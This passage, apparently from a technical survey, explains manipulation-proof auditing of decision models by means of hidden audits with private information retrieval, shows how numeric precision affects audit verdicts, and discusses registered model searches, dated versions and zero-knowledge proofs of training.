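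The provider and the auditor first agree on a large set of candidate cases. The provider records its model's decision on each case and commits to these decisions cryptographically, so it can't change them later. The auditor then draws a random sample of the cases and retrieves only the decisions for that sample. A technique called *private information retrieval* prevents the provider from learning which decisions the auditor retrieved, and the auditor learns nothing about the rest.

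The auditor also includes cases where it already knows the model's genuine answer, for example from using the public service. If the provider gives a different answer to any of them, the auditor has evidence of manipulation. This table compares an ordinary audit with a hidden one, in which the candidate set is twice as large as the audit sample. The auditor tolerates a gap half as large as the provider's real one and already knows 50 answers.

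| Data and groups compared | Altered answers: ordinary → hidden | Chance of detection: ordinary → hidden |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 39 → 156 | 68% → 90% |
| COMPAS, gender | 20 → 79 | 44% → 68% |
| Card defaults, gender | 38 → 152 | 20% → 36% |
| Hate speech, language | 7 → 26 | 1.5% → 2.8% |

Detection is much less likely when one group is small, as in the hate-speech data, because altering a few answers changes the gap a lot. The higher detection rates in the hidden audit also depend on how cautious the provider is. In the ordinary audit, the provider only has to halve its gap. In the hidden audit, it can't know which answers the auditor will draw, so the rates in the table are based on the assumption that it removes the whole gap from the candidate set. A provider that accepted a roughly even chance of failing could remove only half the gap. It would then alter about the same share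 of answers as in the ordinary audit and be no easier to detect.

The protocol requires the provider's cooperation but no change to its model. Retrieving one answer from a 128 MiB database, which could hold up to about a billion yes-or-no decisions, took 28 milliseconds. Running the model on every candidate case requires more computation. The audit covers only these cases, so they must resemble the people the system assesses in practice.

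### Adapting these audits to robustness and privacy

Yan and Zhang note that their method can measure any property that depends only on the inputs and the model, which includes robustness to a fixed list of changes. In the income example, an auditor could measure the share of male applicants who would turn a refusal into an approval by overstating their income by £5,000. These men earn up to £5,000 less than the minimum. They make up 12% of male applicants if the minimum is £40,000 and 14% if it is £45,000, so the same two queries determine the share to within two percentage points.

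With a flexible model, an auditor can't infer the decision on an altered application from the decision on the original, so the auditor has to test the alterations too. For 44 yes-or-no features, each person requires 45 queries, one for the original record and one for each possible flip. A hidden audit with 1,000 candidates would therefore need answers to 45,000 inputs.

Privacy requires a different kind of audit. Queries can't settle whether a particular person's record was used in training, because two models can give the same answer to every query even if only one was trained on that record. Leakage also depends on more than the model's answers. In 2024, Godinot and colleagues described manipulation-proof auditing of privacy as an open problem. To check a membership attack's guesses, the auditor needs to know which records the developer used. Verifying differential privacy requires evidence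 about the training procedure.

### Whether an audit of one model is reproducible

Two auditors with the same model and the same records can still get different decisions, because computers round numbers differently. *Same Model, Different People* (Zhang and Chu, 2026) measured the size of this effect by changing only how the computer ran each model, while keeping the models, records, decision thresholds and audit code fixed.

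The tests used data on income, employment, mortgage applications and hospital readmissions. The models were logistic regression, a small neural network, boosted trees and two language models with 4 and 24 billion parameters. One group of tests changed only the arithmetic. Another used faster configurations that can also round the model's weights or change the software. The table gives results for the smaller language model on an Nvidia H100 chip, compared with very precise 64-bit arithmetic.

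| Configuration | Decisions changed, out of 204,204 | Cost per million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Strict 32-bit arithmetic | 0 | $42.49 |
| TF32, which rounds numbers before multiplying | 41 | $9.81 |
| BF16, a 16-bit format, with the vLLM software | 448 | $12.93 |
| FP8, an 8-bit format, with the vLLM software | 3,654 | $12.40 |

On another Nvidia chip, TF32 changed 39 decisions, but only about 22 of those also changed on the H100. Everyone affected was close to the decision threshold.

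Changing only the arithmetic did not alter any audit verdict in the main tests. When the researchers weighted the census records to represent the population, one gap moved from 4.999 points to just over the study's limit of 5.

The faster configurations changed more verdicts. With FP8, the larger language model selected 54% of people in the employment data instead of 45%, and the gap between men and women fell from 5.7 to 4.2 points. The model therefore passed a test it had failed under strict arithmetic. But when the researchers kept the number of people selected the same, the gap was 5.4 points and the model failed again, so FP8 had not clearly made it fairer. The original gap, with a 95% interval from 4.3 to 7.0 points, was also too close to the limit to settle the verdict.

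Retraining the small neural network with a new random seed changed 6 of 60 verdicts, while changing only the arithmetic changed none. However, rounding still complicates manipulation-proof audits, which repeat old queries to detect a new model. If an answer near the threshold changes, the company may only have moved the same model to another chip.

Zhang and Chu recommend that the auditor name the permitted configurations before the audit, run each at least twice and report the range of results. To do this, the auditor needs access to the model itself or the provider's cooperation, and currently can't verify the settings of a hosted service. The study used public datasets and language models that hadn't been trained for these tasks, so other systems may be more or less stable.

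### Registration, dated versions and proofs of training

A reproducible audit of one model doesn't show how the developer chose it. Chou and colleagues warn that selection among equally accurate models can serve the developer's interest. None of the 54 laws, guidance documents and standards they surveyed requires developers to register their model search beforehand.

The developer would register a search by recording the data, model types, settings, random seeds and selection rule before training. This takes little work for a single analysis, such as expert evidence in a court case, and drug trials already work this way. It's harder for a lender that retrains every month and may change its objectives, because it would have to register each revision. An auditor also needs the code and data to check that the final model came from the plan. A registered search may still be poor, for example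 if it ignores robustness.

A developer can keep dated versions of a model so that a court can examine the one behind a disputed decision. This takes few resources and suits models that change often. The developer can also publish a cryptographic commitment to each version, a short code that fixes the file's contents without revealing them. The commitment and a record of the numerical settings would address the risk of the developer switching models after an audit more directly than thousands of extra queries would. The auditor still has to check that the live service uses the committed version.

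An auditor can make some checks without access to the weights. In a *zero-knowledge proof*, the developer proves a statement without revealing the information behind it. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) uses this kind of proof to show that a language model with committed weights achieves a stated result on public data.

Proofs of training link a model to its training data. *ZKBoost* (2026) describes a way to prove that a boosted-tree model is the output of a specified training algorithm on a committed dataset, without revealing the model or the data. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) notes that proofs of training generally assume the dataset is authentic, which someone must check separately. A valid proof for one model also doesn't show how many others the developer trained and rejected.

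The effort required for verification depends heavily on the model. According to *Training Witnesses* (2026), proving every training step is impractical at large scale. Statistical checks take fewer resources but can miss undeclared data, while saving intermediate versions and repeating parts of the training takes substantial resources from both sides. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes two systems that are closer to what a lender might need. Confidential-PROFITT proves that training a decision tree respected fairness constraints. ZkAudit has the developer commit to the data and weights, after which auditors can request other calculations. An auditor could in principle use it to request the share of records for which a one-feature attack fools the model.

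An auditor with confidential access to the training records can carry out the widest range of audits, from listing near-optimal trees to testing privacy attacks. For a small tree, this takes little computation, and most of the cost is for secure facilities, qualified staff and legal agreements. The auditor must also protect the records from a breach. But access doesn't let the auditor confirm that the developer supplied every record or disclosed every candidate model, so it works best with a registered search plan and dated versions.
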